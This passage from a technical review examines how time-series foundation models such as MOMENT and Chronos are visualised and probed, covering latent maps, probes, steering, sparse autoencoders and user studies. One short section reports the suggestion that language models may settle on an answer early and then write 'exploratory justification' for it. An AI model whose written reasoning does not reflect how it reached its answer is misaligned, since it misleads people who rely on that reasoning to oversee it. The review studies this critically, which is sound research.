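On S1, the small model gave five tangled clusters, four of which contained windows from the whole series. DeepVATS's own encoder had drawn three separate loops for the same series, with the same window length and stride. The base model did better. It separated the second segment and began to separate the fourth, which are the two noisiest segments. MOMENT may therefore have been responding to how rough each window was, and the same may be true of the DeepVATS map of S1.

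The S2 result is the clearest case of extra training making a map worse. An analyst looking for unusual dots would probably check the corner of a cluster, but would have no reason to check the middle. Both positions are less conspicuous than the group of dots off the main path that DeepVATS's own encoder produced in its test with a disturbed hour.

A larger model helped in some cases. The large model gave the best map of Kohl's, even though its error there was only about 7% below the small model's. On M-Toy, the small model did best before fine-tuning. The three sizes differ so little in error that the study cannot show much about how error relates to clarity within MOMENT.

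MOMENT did save time. On Kohl's, the small model computed its embeddings in 0.15 seconds and the large one in 0.39. Fine-tuning the small model took some 20 seconds, about 130 times as long as computing its embeddings. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues conclude that small foundation models are worth including in such tools for their speed, and that the gains from fine-tuning do not fully justify the wait.

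### Why MOMENT's published figures look clearer

The paper that introduced MOMENT has much tidier plots. Goswami and colleagues generated sine waves, varying one property at a time, such as the frequency or the shape of an added trend. They embedded each wave with MOMENT and plotted the embeddings with PCA and t-SNE. The points were arranged by the property that varied, from which they concluded that MOMENT captures trend, frequency and phase.

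This is a much easier test than S1, where the windows differ in several ways at once, including the time of day they start, the noise and the strengths of the waves. Here only one number changes from wave to wave, so the inputs lie along a curve, and a network whose output changes smoothly with its input will turn that curve into another curve. Colouring the dots by that number then gives an orderly picture, possibly even with an untrained network.

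The two studies also use "trend" to mean different things. Goswami and colleagues varied the power of a polynomial from 1/8 to 8, so some of their series rose early and flattened while others stayed flat and rose late. Each input contained its whole trend. In S3 the series rises at a constant rate, so two windows from the same time of day on different days have the same shape and differ only in level. MOMENT's rescaling removes that difference, so the network receives almost no information about the rise, however large or accurate the network is, and a better projection would not recover it.

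For Kohl's, the same rescaling hides much of the growth, because it makes a small peak from an early year and a large one from a later year look alike. Someone who wanted trends on the map could add each window's mean and standard deviation to its embedding.

In their other figures, which use real data, Goswami and colleagues plotted the three largest datasets of a classification archive. The classes formed distinct groups although MOMENT had not been trained on their labels. A classifier trained on MOMENT's embeddings averaged 79% accuracy over 91 datasets from the archive, behind four methods built for classification. So MOMENT's embeddings can hold useful distinctions. But those datasets consist of separate recordings, each with one label, whereas DeepVATS cuts one long recording into overlapping pieces.

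### Why a lower loss need not give a clearer map

The loss does not depend on distances in the latent space. The DeepVATS decoder only takes weighted sums of features, so if we multiply one feature by 10 and divide its weights by 10, the outputs and the loss stay the same. The distances between points change, though, so the map can change completely.

Suppose a network has one feature that is 0 in one segment and 1 in another, and a second feature that varies between −1 and 1 with the time of day. The segments are visible on a plot of the two features. If an equally accurate network has the same features but with the second multiplied by 10, the daily variation is 20 wide while the gap between segments is still 1. An analyst looking at the second network's plot would see the daily cycle and might miss the segments.

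DeepVATS also computes the loss before averaging the features over the window, so training does not use the averages shown on the map.

**The window may be too short for MOMENT.** A 54-step window fills only about a tenth of MOMENT's 512-step input. If DeepVATS skips partly padded patches, as the converted version of MOMENT does, it averages only six of the 64 patches to embed a 54-step window, and only two to embed a 17-step window.

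Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues asked whether the window size was hiding information from the model, but pursued fine-tuning instead. Short windows do not by themselves prevent a model from capturing useful information. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) found that simple classifiers could recognise shifts and trends in MOMENT's embeddings of 128-step windows. However, those changes happened inside each window, so rescaling did not remove them.

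This explanation is easy to test because S1 is generated from a formula and its readings are 20-minute averages. Sampling the same 18 hours about every two minutes would fill MOMENT's whole input.

**The projection may hide a difference that the embeddings contain.** Suppose embeddings have 512 numbers, as in the small version of MOMENT, and two equally large segments have centres 4 units apart in one direction, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A rule that uses only that direction would assign 98% of the windows to the correct segment. But the typical distance between two windows is 32.0 within a segment and 32.2 between segments. With 1,000 windows, about a third of each window's 15 nearest neighbours would come from the other segment, and UMAP would tend to mix the two.

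PCA would find the difference in this example, because the variance in that direction is five times the variance in any other direction. PCA would miss the difference if the daily cycle varied more. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest trying PCA without UMAP, and also t-SNE, to see how much the projection matters.

The verdicts are subjective. The same people chose the series, ran the models and judged the maps, and their descriptions do not always agree. For S1, they write that the small model detected only the second segment, but in their summary table they say it started to detect the first three. The table also lists clear detection of the second segment as a strength of the base model and lost precision on that segment as a weakness. Their overall verdict is more believable than the details, because they had just connected MOMENT to DeepVATS and had little reason to want poor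 maps.

### Accurate forecasters with disordered states

Forecasting models can also be accurate without an orderly latent space. In *From Observations to States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied iTransformer, a transformer that forecasts many variables together, on a dataset of electricity use by 321 customers. Its forecasts were accurate, but successive time steps that lay close together on a t-SNE plot of the raw data were scattered on a plot of the model's embeddings. The average distance between neighbouring time steps was 12.94 in the data and 94.03 in the latent space. The researchers call this scattering *latent chaos*, and found it in a second type of forecaster and on a second dataset.

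Their explanation resembles the argument about rescaled features. Losses such as the mean squared error measure how accurate the predicted values are but not how the latent state moves from one step to the next, so a model can do well by combining simple regularities, such as daily cycles and a tendency to return to the average.

The two distances are hard to compare, because multiplying every latent number by ten would multiply the distance by ten without affecting the forecasts. Dividing each distance by the average distance between random time steps in the same space would make the comparison fairer. It is also unclear what counts as the embedding of a single time step in iTransformer, which encodes each variable's whole history at once. The scatter on the t-SNE plots is better evidence than the distances because it does not depend on the scale.

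Yang and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on individual time steps, froze it, and trained the forecaster to predict the autoencoder's embeddings of future steps instead of the readings. The embeddings became more orderly, and the forecasts' mean squared error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons across six models and six datasets. For iTransformer on the electricity data, it fell from 0.268 to 0.194. Adding a loss on the decoded readings and fine-tuning the autoencoder raised the error to at least 0.297.

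Accuracy and order can therefore improve together when the training target encourages both. Order may not have caused the better forecasts in this experiment, however, because the autoencoder may have helped in other ways, such as by removing noise. *EIDOS* (2026) applies a similar idea by training a foundation model to predict the embeddings of the next stretch of a series.

### Simple and complex encoders

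Labelled data makes judging a map less subjective, because the map can be scored. Leiditz Thorsson and Naumanen (2026) used labels in *Representation Learning for Clustering and Analysis of High-Dimensional Time-Series Data*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. They encoded anomalous windows from six machines in the SMD server dataset in different ways, grouped them with clustering algorithms and checked whether the groups matched the machines.

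They scored the clustering with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It counts the pairs of windows that are grouped together in both the clustering and the true labels, or separated in both, and corrects for chance. A perfect match scores 1 and random grouping scores about 0. The table also gives each method's F1 for detecting anomalies on one of the machines.

| Encoder | Detection F1 | ARI in the latent space | ARI after UMAP |
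|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw windows) | – | 0.24 | – |
| PCA | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Transformer autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| LSTM autoencoder, which reads the window step by step | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| OmniAnomaly, a probabilistic detector | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

OmniAnomaly was the best of eleven detectors but had the lowest score after UMAP. The LSTM autoencoder ranked ninth at detection but gave the best clusters. Leiditz Thorsson and Naumanen suggest that training for reconstruction or detection does not directly reward separate clusters.

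Combining PCA with UMAP raised the score from 0.24 to 0.57. Replacing PCA with the LSTM added only 0.04 and took about 100 times as long to train. The SMD comparison does not include UMAP on the raw windows, so the first gain may come more from UMAP than from any encoder. UMAP also raised the scores of most encoders, so on these data the projection usually made the groups clearer.

These are the best scores from several clustering methods, selected using the labels, so an engineer without labels would do worse. The silhouette score needs no labels, but an engineer relying on it would have chosen the transformer autoencoder (0.68) over the LSTM (0.59). Groups can be compact and well separated without matching the categories of interest.

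The pattern did not hold on SMAP, the NASA spacecraft data, where OmniAnomaly was best at both detection and grouping, with an ARI of 0.49. The raw windows scored 0.43, higher than most of the encoders. Across the two datasets, detection accuracy did not consistently predict the quality of the groups.

### What a stronger test would need

Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues compared networks that differ in size, layers, training data, input length and how they treat each window's level, so differences between the maps cannot be attributed to any one of these factors. A better test would vary accuracy and little else. One could save the DeepVATS encoder at several points during training, chosen so that its error on a held-out final stretch of the series falls by a factor of three or four from first to last, and draw a map from each saved version with the same window length and stride.

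The maps also need a score. The true segment is known for every S1 window except those that straddle a boundary. For each window, a program could find the nearest neighbours that do not overlap it and count how many come from the same segment, first in the latent space and then on the map. A high count in the latent space and a low one on the map would suggest that the projection lost the separation between segments. Low counts in both would suggest that the encoder or the averaging lost it, although a trained classifier might still find a difference that the counts don't show. For S2, the program could rank all windows by their distance to their nearest non-overlapping neighbours and check how near the top the disturbed ones are.

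One series of each kind is too few to compare encoders. The formulas behind S1 and S2 can generate more versions, with different noise and with disturbances in different places, and UMAP should be run several times on each. If two runs of the same encoder differ as much as two encoders do, the difference between the encoders can't be attributed to the encoders themselves.

Judgement by eye still matters because people will use the maps. Judges should see the maps in random order without knowing how each was made, and some should come from raw windows and untrained encoders. If the judges find the four segments as often on the maps from raw windows and untrained encoders as on MOMENT's, training has not made the picture clearer.

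## Testing what a time-series model encodes and uses

MOMENT's maps of S1 in DeepVATS mixed windows from different segments, but a classifier trained on the embeddings might still have told the segments apart. Even then, MOMENT might not have used the difference. A property can be visible on a projection even if a simple classifier cannot detect it in the embeddings, and a classifier can detect a property that the network does not use to compute its output.

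### A forecaster with three numbers

Suppose a network that forecasts Vilanova's count turns each window into three numbers, a, b and c. In the plane of a and b, weekend windows lie on a circle of radius 1 and working-day windows on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. A window's position on its circle depends on the time of day. The number c is 1 if the window contains a gap in the sensor data and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a weighted sum of a and b, so c has no effect on it.

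A PCA map shows a and b, because they vary most, and the two types of day appear as two rings, one inside the other. A linear classifier cannot separate the rings because its boundary is flat. If both types of day are equally common, the best flat boundary has every weekend window on one side and only 39% of the working-day windows on the other, so the classifier is right 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that could compute a² + b² would always be right, so whether a property counts as readable depends on the classifier.

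A linear classifier can detect the sensor gaps without error from c alone, but switching c from 0 to 1 would leave the forecast unchanged. The PCA map also omits c, so a property that a classifier can detect need not be visible on the map.

### Probes on each layer

Most probes are linear, predicting a property as w·z + v, where z is the embedding. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant v on examples whose property they know, leaving the network unchanged, and test the probe on other examples.

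Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, trained linear probes on every layer of MOMENT and of Chronos, a family of forecasting models from Amazon. They generated seven kinds of series: readings that keep returning to a fixed mean, level shifts, random walks, sums of sine waves, sine waves with a stretched and squeezed time axis, straight trends, and changes of variance. The task was to predict a parameter of each series, such as the slope of a trend or the time of a level shift.

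For most kinds, the probe's error fell by the second layer and then stayed about the same. Changes of variance became easier to read in later layers. Sums of sine waves and stretched waves were the hardest to read, and their UMAP plots were also fragmented or tangled. Errors were lower for Chronos than for MOMENT throughout.

A linear probe can have a high error even when the network still encodes a wave's frequency, because it also fails on arrangements like the two rings. Some of the error may also come from the input. Pandey and colleagues rescale each trend series to the same mean and spread, so two steep trends with little noise become almost the same line, and no probe could recover their original slopes.

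Real series combine several of these patterns. Pandey and colleagues combined them by adding two series, or by switching from one pattern to another partway through and then back. They report that probes trained on single patterns did worse on combinations, and conclude that the patterns interfere with each other in the embeddings.

Their other test looks more favourable. They added the embeddings of two separate patterns and compared the sum with the embedding of the combined series, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 1 in most layers of Chronos but lower in the first and last, especially for short series.

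Both results can be right, because cosine similarity can be high even when little of interest matches. Suppose all embeddings share a common part of length 10, and the part specific to each series has length 1. Even if the specific part of the combined series is unrelated to those of its two components, the cosine similarity is 0.99. A probe relies on the specific part and would fail. Pandey and colleagues also measured the relative distance between the sum and the combined embedding, which is a stricter test. By that measure, sums of sine waves with a level shift did much worse than the other combinations. A vibration sensor whose readings suddenly jump to a new level would produce such a series.

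### What simple statistics can already tell

A probe's score means little without a comparison. In their study of shifts and trends, Choi and colleagues generated windows of 128 steps in which nothing changed, the mean or the variance changed halfway, or a linear trend ran throughout. They trained a linear classifier to identify the type of window from a model's embedding. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on ordinary window statistics, such as the mean, spread and quantiles, and another on those statistics plus the slope and a few measures of how successive readings relate.

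The table gives the F1 averaged over the four types, where guessing scores about 0.25. The mean moved by about 3 to 8 times the normal spread of the readings at strength 1, and by about 0.7 to 2 times that spread at strength 0.25.

| Input to the classifier | Strength 1 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 embeddings | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| MOMENT embeddings | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
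| TOTEM embeddings | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Simple statistics | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Simple statistics, slope and relations between readings | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The simple statistics beat every network on strong changes. On moderate ones, Chronos-2, a later model in the Chronos family, was clearly ahead, while MOMENT only matched the longer list of statistics. MOMENT's embeddings contain the shifts, but a linear classifier did no better with them than with a few easily computed statistics.

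TOTEM, which turns stretches of a series into discrete codes, tended to classify windows with a mean shift as unchanged. An analyst looking for level shifts in its embeddings could therefore miss many. The networks did better with longer windows. At strength 0.25 and a window of 512 steps, Chronos-2 scored 0.89 and MOMENT 0.79, against 0.76 for the longer list of statistics.

Choi and colleagues also plotted Chronos-2 embeddings with UMAP and found that windows with and without a shift formed distinct clusters. They point out that the plot alone does not show whether a linear classifier can tell the two groups apart.

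### Adding a direction to the activations

A probe finds information whether or not the network uses it. To test use, researchers change the activations and watch the output.

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, did this with MOMENT and Chronos, a technique known as *steering*. They gave the model many constant series and many sine waves, and recorded the activations at every layer and every position in the window. The steering matrix for layer i is

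S_i = (median activations for sine waves) − (median activations for constant series).

They then gave the model a constant series and replaced the activations h_i at each layer with h_i + λS_i, where λ sets the strength. The output became a wave. A matrix made from rising trends produced a rising output, and a mixture of the two matrices produced a rising wave. Steering at a single position was not enough.

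A steering strength (λ) of 1 worked for MOMENT, while Chronos needed about 0.1. Wiliński and colleagues advise staying between 0.1 and 2, because a stronger push moves the activations outside their usual range and can make the output meaningless. A strange output after a strong push is therefore weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Even a clean result supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. In the settings Wiliński and colleagues list, every sine wave has a height of 50 and a period of 128 steps, and the waves differ only in a vertical shift, which MOMENT's rescaling removes. The steering matrix also has separate entries for each position in the window, so it could be a stored copy of one wave rather than a general representation of periodicity. And because the steering is also applied at the last layer, the output layer receives nearly the same activations as it would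 for that wave, so it would produce the wave whatever the earlier layers did.

Wiliński and colleagues plotted the activations with PCA and found that those of the steered series now lay among those of the real sine waves. This has to happen at λ = 1, because adding the difference between two groups to a member of one group moves it to the other. A more demanding test would steer with waves of one period and check whether a model given a different wave changes sensibly, or steer at one early layer and let the rest of the network respond.

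Wiliński and colleagues also tried steering on heartbeat recordings. A classifier working on MOMENT's activations had correctly labelled 30 heartbeats as normal. After steering towards abnormal heartbeats, it labelled all 30 as abnormal, so the true success rate is probably above 90%. But the classifier works on the same activations that the steering moved, so the result does not show that a cardiologist would see an abnormal heartbeat in the corresponding signal. The researchers report no comparison with a push of the same size in a random direction, which would show how easily the classifier's label changes.

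### When a readable property does not respond

*EIDOS* tests a similar idea on three forecasters, including its own model, which trains by predicting embeddings. By a measure of linear separation, both EIDOS and Chronos-2 distinguished series with a trend, although Chronos-2 needed twelve layers to reach the separation EIDOS reached in six. The study then added the direction the probe had found to the last layer's activations for a flat series, just before the layer that produces the forecast.

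With EIDOS, the flat forecast began to rise, and a stronger push made it rise more steeply. Chronos-2's forecasts stayed almost flat, so although the trend was readable in the model, the forecasts barely responded to it.

The experiment cannot rule out that Chronos-2 uses trends. Suppose one activation exactly equals the trend, another equals the trend plus some noise, and the output layer uses only the noisy one. A probe would put all its weight on the exact copy, so shifting the activations along the probe's direction would not change the forecast, even though the trend determines it. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations, which resembles what Wiliński and colleagues added, would shift both copies and so change the forecast.

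The push could also be the wrong strength for Chronos-2, as the tenfold difference between MOMENT and the older Chronos suggests. A clear response is good evidence that the output depends on the direction, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Researchers need to test several directions, layers and strengths before they can conclude much from a missing response.

### Removing layers

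Researchers can also test a model by removing parts of it. Wiliński and colleagues found groups of neighbouring layers with very similar activations in the large version of MOMENT. They kept the first and last layer of each group and skipped the layers between them, which removed 14 of the model's 24 layers in all.

After fine-tuning, the shortened model forecast about as well as the full one. Its error was at most about 3% higher on each of six datasets, and 9% lower on one of them. Without fine-tuning, the shortened model's mean squared error when filling in gaps was between 39% and 228% higher than the full model's across all nine datasets.

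The skipped layers therefore matter to the model as released, but a little extra training may make up for their absence. A finding that a model uses a layer, or a property found in it, holds for a particular version of the model and task. If an engineer probes MOMENT and then fine-tunes it before deploying it, the probe's findings may no longer apply.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering start from a property that a researcher has already thought of, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* is used to look for properties that nobody has specified in advance. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the model's activations using a large set of *features*, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable property.

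Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the largest of the original Chronos models, which has 710 million parameters. Each takes the 1,024 activations x at one position and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z has 8,192 entries, TopK keeps the 64 largest and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the difference between x and x̂. To name each feature, Mishra compared its activations with the known properties of artificial series, such as trends or level shifts.

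He then tested whether the forecasts depend on individual features. The program sets one feature to zero, rebuilds the activations from the others, puts them back into Chronos and measures the change in forecasting error. It measures error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole range of predicted outcomes with what happened. Lower scores are better.

| Encoder layer | Features with a name | Average rise in error from removing one feature | Largest rise | Error as the number removed grew to 64 |
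|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.05 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 25.8% | 5.15 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 59.8% | 3.73 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

Mishra could name far more features in the last encoder layer than in any other, yet removing 64 of them slightly improved the forecasts. Removing 64 from the middle layer, which has fewer named features, made the error almost ten times as large. Choosing the layer whose features were easiest to understand would therefore have meant studying the one that mattered least to the forecasts.

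Mishra also reports that all 392 single removals raised the error, and concludes that every feature tested is causally relevant. His larger run on the last layer casts doubt on this. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, but when he removed 200 features cumulatively, the error stayed at about 3.59. If each feature had carried its own information, removing all of them should have raised the error far more than removing one.

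The most likely explanation is that most of the damage comes from the autoencoder itself. Removing a feature means replacing the original activations with an imperfect copy, which may hurt the forecast even if the removed feature contributed nothing. Comparing each removal with a run that uses the complete copy would separate the two effects. The imperfect copy alone probably doesn't explain the largest effects, because removing the most important feature in layer 11 raised the error by 30 times as much as removing the median feature did.

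The feature names are also a weak point, since 82.8% of the features across all six places have none. In layer 11, 1,024 features are named "upward level shift" and fewer than ten are named for downward shifts. A network that detects sudden changes would presumably need both, so the imbalance may come from the artificial series or the naming rule. Mishra takes the names in this layer as a sign that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising cycles, but that conclusion depends on the names being accurate. He tested the forecasts on one dataset, from electricity transformers.

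*TimeSAE* applies the method to the large version of MOMENT. Its autoencoder keeps 99.9% of the features inactive at any one time and reproduces 79% of the variance in the activations. Increasing particular features shifted the forecasts by predictable amounts, which is better evidence that the model uses them than their names alone. But the features miss the other 21% of the variance, which could include some of what the model uses. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* also found features that match coherent patterns over time, and calls the work an initial step. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies the approach to medical data.

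Sparse autoencoders became popular because large language models seem to represent more properties than they have activations by letting the properties overlap, which is called *superposition*. Small forecasting models may not need to do this. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) found no sign of superposition in a small transformer trained for one forecasting task, after varying the number of features in the autoencoder and intervening on them. For an encoder as small as DeepVATS's, it may be worth examining the 128 numbers directly before training an autoencoder to split them further.

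### Turning changed embeddings back into series

Even a named feature is hard to picture. An analyst can instead change an embedding, decode it and look at the resulting series.

Schneider, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Anomalies within Time Series using Local Neural Transformations*, used a decoder to understand an anomaly detector that learns 12 transformations. Each transformation multiplies the numbers in an embedding by factors between 0 and 1. The detector has no decoder of its own, so they trained one to reconstruct the original data from its embeddings, keeping the encoder fixed. They then gave the decoder the transformed embeddings.

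The recordings came from a small water-treatment plant built for security research. In one stretch, two signals jump at about the same time, and ten others follow after a delay. One transformation removed this delay from the decoded series, and another lengthened it. An engineer can recognise a change in the delay between sensors, so this result is more informative than a list of altered activations.

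Schneider and colleagues displayed five of the twelve transformations, chosen because they were interpretable, and described their interpretations as "still rather high-level". The other seven may have no simple description.

The decoder also limits what the picture can show. The two-car-park autoencoder in the section on anomaly scores gives both car parks the same value for every embedding, so no change to the embedding can produce a picture of drivers switching between them. A decoder trained only on real embeddings may also produce arbitrary output when a changed embedding lies far from all of them. A simple check is to encode the decoded series again. If the result is close to the changed embedding, the encoder at least treats the decoded series as equivalent to it. Otherwise, the picture shows how the decoder handles unfamiliar input.

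### Paths of a language model's reasoning

Connected plots are also used for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws each step of the text as a point, so a chain of reasoning becomes a path that ends near an answer.

The points do not come from the model's internal activations. The method works on multiple-choice questions. After each sentence, the program measures how probable the model would find each answer option if it came next. For option c, which consists of |c| tokens (words or pieces of words), the distance is

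d(s, c) = p(c | s)^(−1/|c|),

where s is the question and the reasoning so far. The program then divides the distances by their total. If four one-token options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the distances are 2, 4, 8 and 8, and the point is (0.09, 0.18, 0.36, 0.36). To combine many questions on one map, the program always lists the correct option first, and t-SNE arranges the points on the page.

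Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes on 50 mathematics problems. Larger models answered more accurately and moved towards the correct answer more directly. For a given model, chains that ended in a wrong answer tended to settle on it early, often 20% to 40% of the way through, while correct chains usually settled only in the last fifth. A small classifier trained on the distances could help predict which chains were right, and weighting the chains' votes by its predictions improved accuracy for most models and datasets.

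Part of the pattern in the plots follows from how they are made. They separate chains by whether the final answer was right, and a chain that ends by choosing an option will normally end close to that option. The interesting finding is therefore when the paths settle.

The accompanying uncertainty measure may also mislead. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as the entropy of the distances, and interpret a low value as a strong preference for one option. But the entropy of distances behaves differently from the entropy of probabilities. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the measure is 1.12. If it has almost ruled out one option and is evenly split between the other three, the measure is only 0.38, although the model is much less sure of the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the measure mostly rose as the reasoning went on, and attribute this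 to the model exploring alternatives. The measure could also rise because the model was becoming more certain.

The path also omits almost everything about the reasoning. With four options, each point has only three independent numbers. Two chains that use different methods, one of them wrong, can pass through the same points if they make the same answers probable at the same time. A sentence that sets up an equation may be essential to the solution but leave the point where it was, because it does not yet make any option more probable.

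The path also doesn't show whether the written steps led to the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models often settle on an answer early and then produce "exploratory justification". A model that works out its answer and one that justifies an answer it already had could trace similar paths. Zhou and colleagues analysed only finished chains, without altering them. A researcher could test whether a step matters by deleting it or replacing it with a wrong one, letting the model continue from there, and checking how much more often the answer changes than when the model continues from the unaltered text.

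## What studies with users show

Probes and interventions test a network, but finding out whether people read a map of its latent space correctly takes experiments with people. De Bodt and colleagues note that user studies of projections are relatively rare, and only a few involve time series. The main one is a 2021 study by Ali and colleagues, two of whom had also developed TimeCluster.

### Selecting known patterns

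The study used the cormorant recording from the TimeCluster paper, in which the bird dives and surfaces 71 times, and an autoencoder with the same design as TimeCluster's. The participants were 20 students and researchers at Swansea University, all with scientific backgrounds. Each saw an example of the surfacing pattern and had to select every similar stretch in the recording.

They did this four times in random order, once with the line chart alone and once each with a PCA, UMAP and t-SNE map of the embeddings linked to the chart. Participants then repeated all four tasks for the diving pattern. The table gives averages over both patterns.

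| View | Time per pattern | F1 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart alone | 217 s | 0.984 | 0.745 |
| Line chart and PCA map | 29 s | 0.975 | 0.859 |
| Line chart and UMAP map | 31 s | 0.987 | 0.874 |
| Line chart and t-SNE map | 99 s | 0.756 | 0.526 |

The F1 score measures whether people selected the right occurrences. The Jaccard index measures how closely a selection matched the true start and end, and is 1 for a perfect match.

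People worked about seven times as fast with a PCA or UMAP map as with the line chart alone. Ali and colleagues conclude that linked views improve both speed and accuracy, but only the boundaries of the selections became more accurate. People found nearly all the occurrences with or without the map. More accurate boundaries matter to a biologist measuring how long each dive lasted, but much less to one counting dives.

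The t-SNE map was hard to use, and more than a third of the selections participants made with it (1,547 of 4,390) were wrong. t-SNE had split each behaviour into pieces and scattered them across the map, so a box around one piece often included unrelated windows. Participants expected that moving the box slightly would bring in the rest of a pattern. This worked on the PCA and UMAP maps but not on the t-SNE map, which some participants found confusing. They tended to search a map from top to bottom, which should have made the t-SNE map easier to search because its main clusters were near the top.

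A study with twenty people is enough to show that this t-SNE map was a poor tool, but it is weaker evidence about t-SNE maps in general. Ali and colleagues retrained the autoencoder several times and report that t-SNE kept splitting the patterns, but nobody tried to label the recording with those other maps.

The published counts are also lower than expected. Twenty people looking for 71 occurrences should produce about 1,420 hits and misses, but the results for the line chart and the surfacing pattern contain only 1,281. Some sessions may be missing, but the differences in speed are so large that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

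Participants always labelled the surfacing pattern before the diving one. Their average time fell from 39 seconds for surfacing to 23 for diving with UMAP and from 38 to 20 with PCA, but only from 221 to 213 with the line chart. They may have learned to use the maps, or the dives may have been easier to find on them.

One of Ali and colleagues' research questions was whether people find some projection methods more difficult than others. They answer it from observation and a debriefing, and report no ratings.

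### Where the speed came from

With the line chart alone, participants had to scroll through the recording and mark 71 stretches one at a time. A map let them mark dozens at once. Much of the sevenfold gain may come from this bulk selection, which does not require a map. TimeCluster's search by example, for instance, also works from the line chart. Ali and colleagues mention two other programs that offer search by example, but their experiment did not test it. If it were as fast as the maps, the case for drawing a latent space would be much weaker for this task.

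The experiment does not show what the neural network contributed either, because all three maps used the same autoencoder, even though the paper lists it among the techniques it examines. Ali and colleagues also drew a PCA map of the raw windows, which merged swimming on the surface with flying, two behaviours the autoencoder separated. But participants did not use that map, and they did not have to find either of those behaviours. They might have selected the dives just as quickly on the PCA map.

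The maps also took time to prepare. Training the autoencoder took 41 minutes. PCA then took one second, UMAP three and a half minutes and t-SNE almost two and a half hours. The UMAP map saved a person about three minutes per pattern, so someone who had to wait for it would recover the preparation time after about 14 patterns. It is worthwhile for a biologist who has many behaviours to label or can leave the computer running overnight.

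Participants always knew what they were looking for. Both patterns had distinctive shapes and recurred 71 times, so they formed dense groups on the map. An unknown anomaly may appear as only a few dots, with no example to compare them with. The participants' mistakes also had no consequences outside the experiment, whereas missing a fault or stopping a machine needlessly has real consequences for an engineer. Participants were not asked what the autoencoder had learned. The study is good evidence that linked maps speed up the labelling of known, frequent patterns, but it supports few other conclusions.

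### Reading clusters, distances and density

A larger experiment tested how well people read projections in general. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 60 participants, nearly all graduate students, looked at maps of eight datasets, each projected with 12 methods. All the dots were grey, except any that the task gave participants as a starting point, and participants drew around their answers with a lasso.

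The researchers then compared each selection with the known classes, and measured distance and density in the original data. The table gives the precision, which is the share of selected dots that belonged to the right cluster. The last column gives the precision expected from someone who picked a true cluster at random and drew around it perfectly, calculated from the number of clusters in each dataset.

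| Task | Average over 12 methods | Best method | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw around every cluster | 0.69 | 0.89 (UMAP) | – |
| Draw around the cluster that contains a marked dot | 0.67 | 0.86 (UMAP) | – |
| Find the cluster nearest to a marked one | 0.32 | 0.44 (UMAP) | 0.28 |
| Find the densest cluster | 0.29 | 0.41 (t-SNLE, a linear relative of t-SNE) | 0.21 |

People were good at seeing clusters but bad at judging how far apart or how dense they were. On the average map, they did only slightly better than the random picker at judging distance and density. One would expect this with t-SNE and UMAP, which distort gaps and cluster sizes, but people also did badly with PCA, scoring 0.39 for distance and 0.34 for density.

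UMAP scored higher than PCA on distance, even though PCA preserves distances better. This may be partly because the score depends on both choosing the right cluster and drawing around it. Clusters often overlap in PCA projections, so participants who chose the right cluster could still lose precision by including part of its neighbour. Participants' selections contained more of the correct cluster with PCA than with UMAP (recall of 0.74 against 0.54).

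The conditions were also easier than an analyst would normally have. For the eight methods with an adjustable setting, 20 other students had chosen the best of five versions of each map, knowing how many classes there were and how large each one was. Xia and colleagues also picked only datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one projection. An analyst with a new recording knows none of this, so 0.89 is probably near the upper end of what to expect.

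t-SNE did almost as well as UMAP at showing clusters here, with a precision of 0.85, although it was the worst of the three maps in the cormorant experiment. The data probably explain the difference. Xia and colleagues' datasets consist of separate items such as images of faces or samples of olive oil, which can form separate groups. Overlapping windows of one recording form continuous paths, and t-SNE tends to cut such paths into pieces. Results from ordinary data therefore do not carry over automatically to time series.

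None of the four tasks involved outliers. There appears to be no controlled study of how often people miss a true outlier on a t-SNE or UMAP map, or mistake an ordinary point for one. This is the most important gap for anomaly detection, since the mathematics of these methods gives reason to expect both errors.

### Which maps people prefer

Xia and colleagues also asked participants to rank the 12 maps of each dataset by how well they separated the clusters. First place earned 12 points and last place 1. UMAP averaged 9.3, t-SNE 8.6 and PCA 5.9. These preferences matched performance on the first task fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.75. They are less useful for choosing a map to judge distances, because PCA performed close to UMAP on that task even though participants ranked it far lower.

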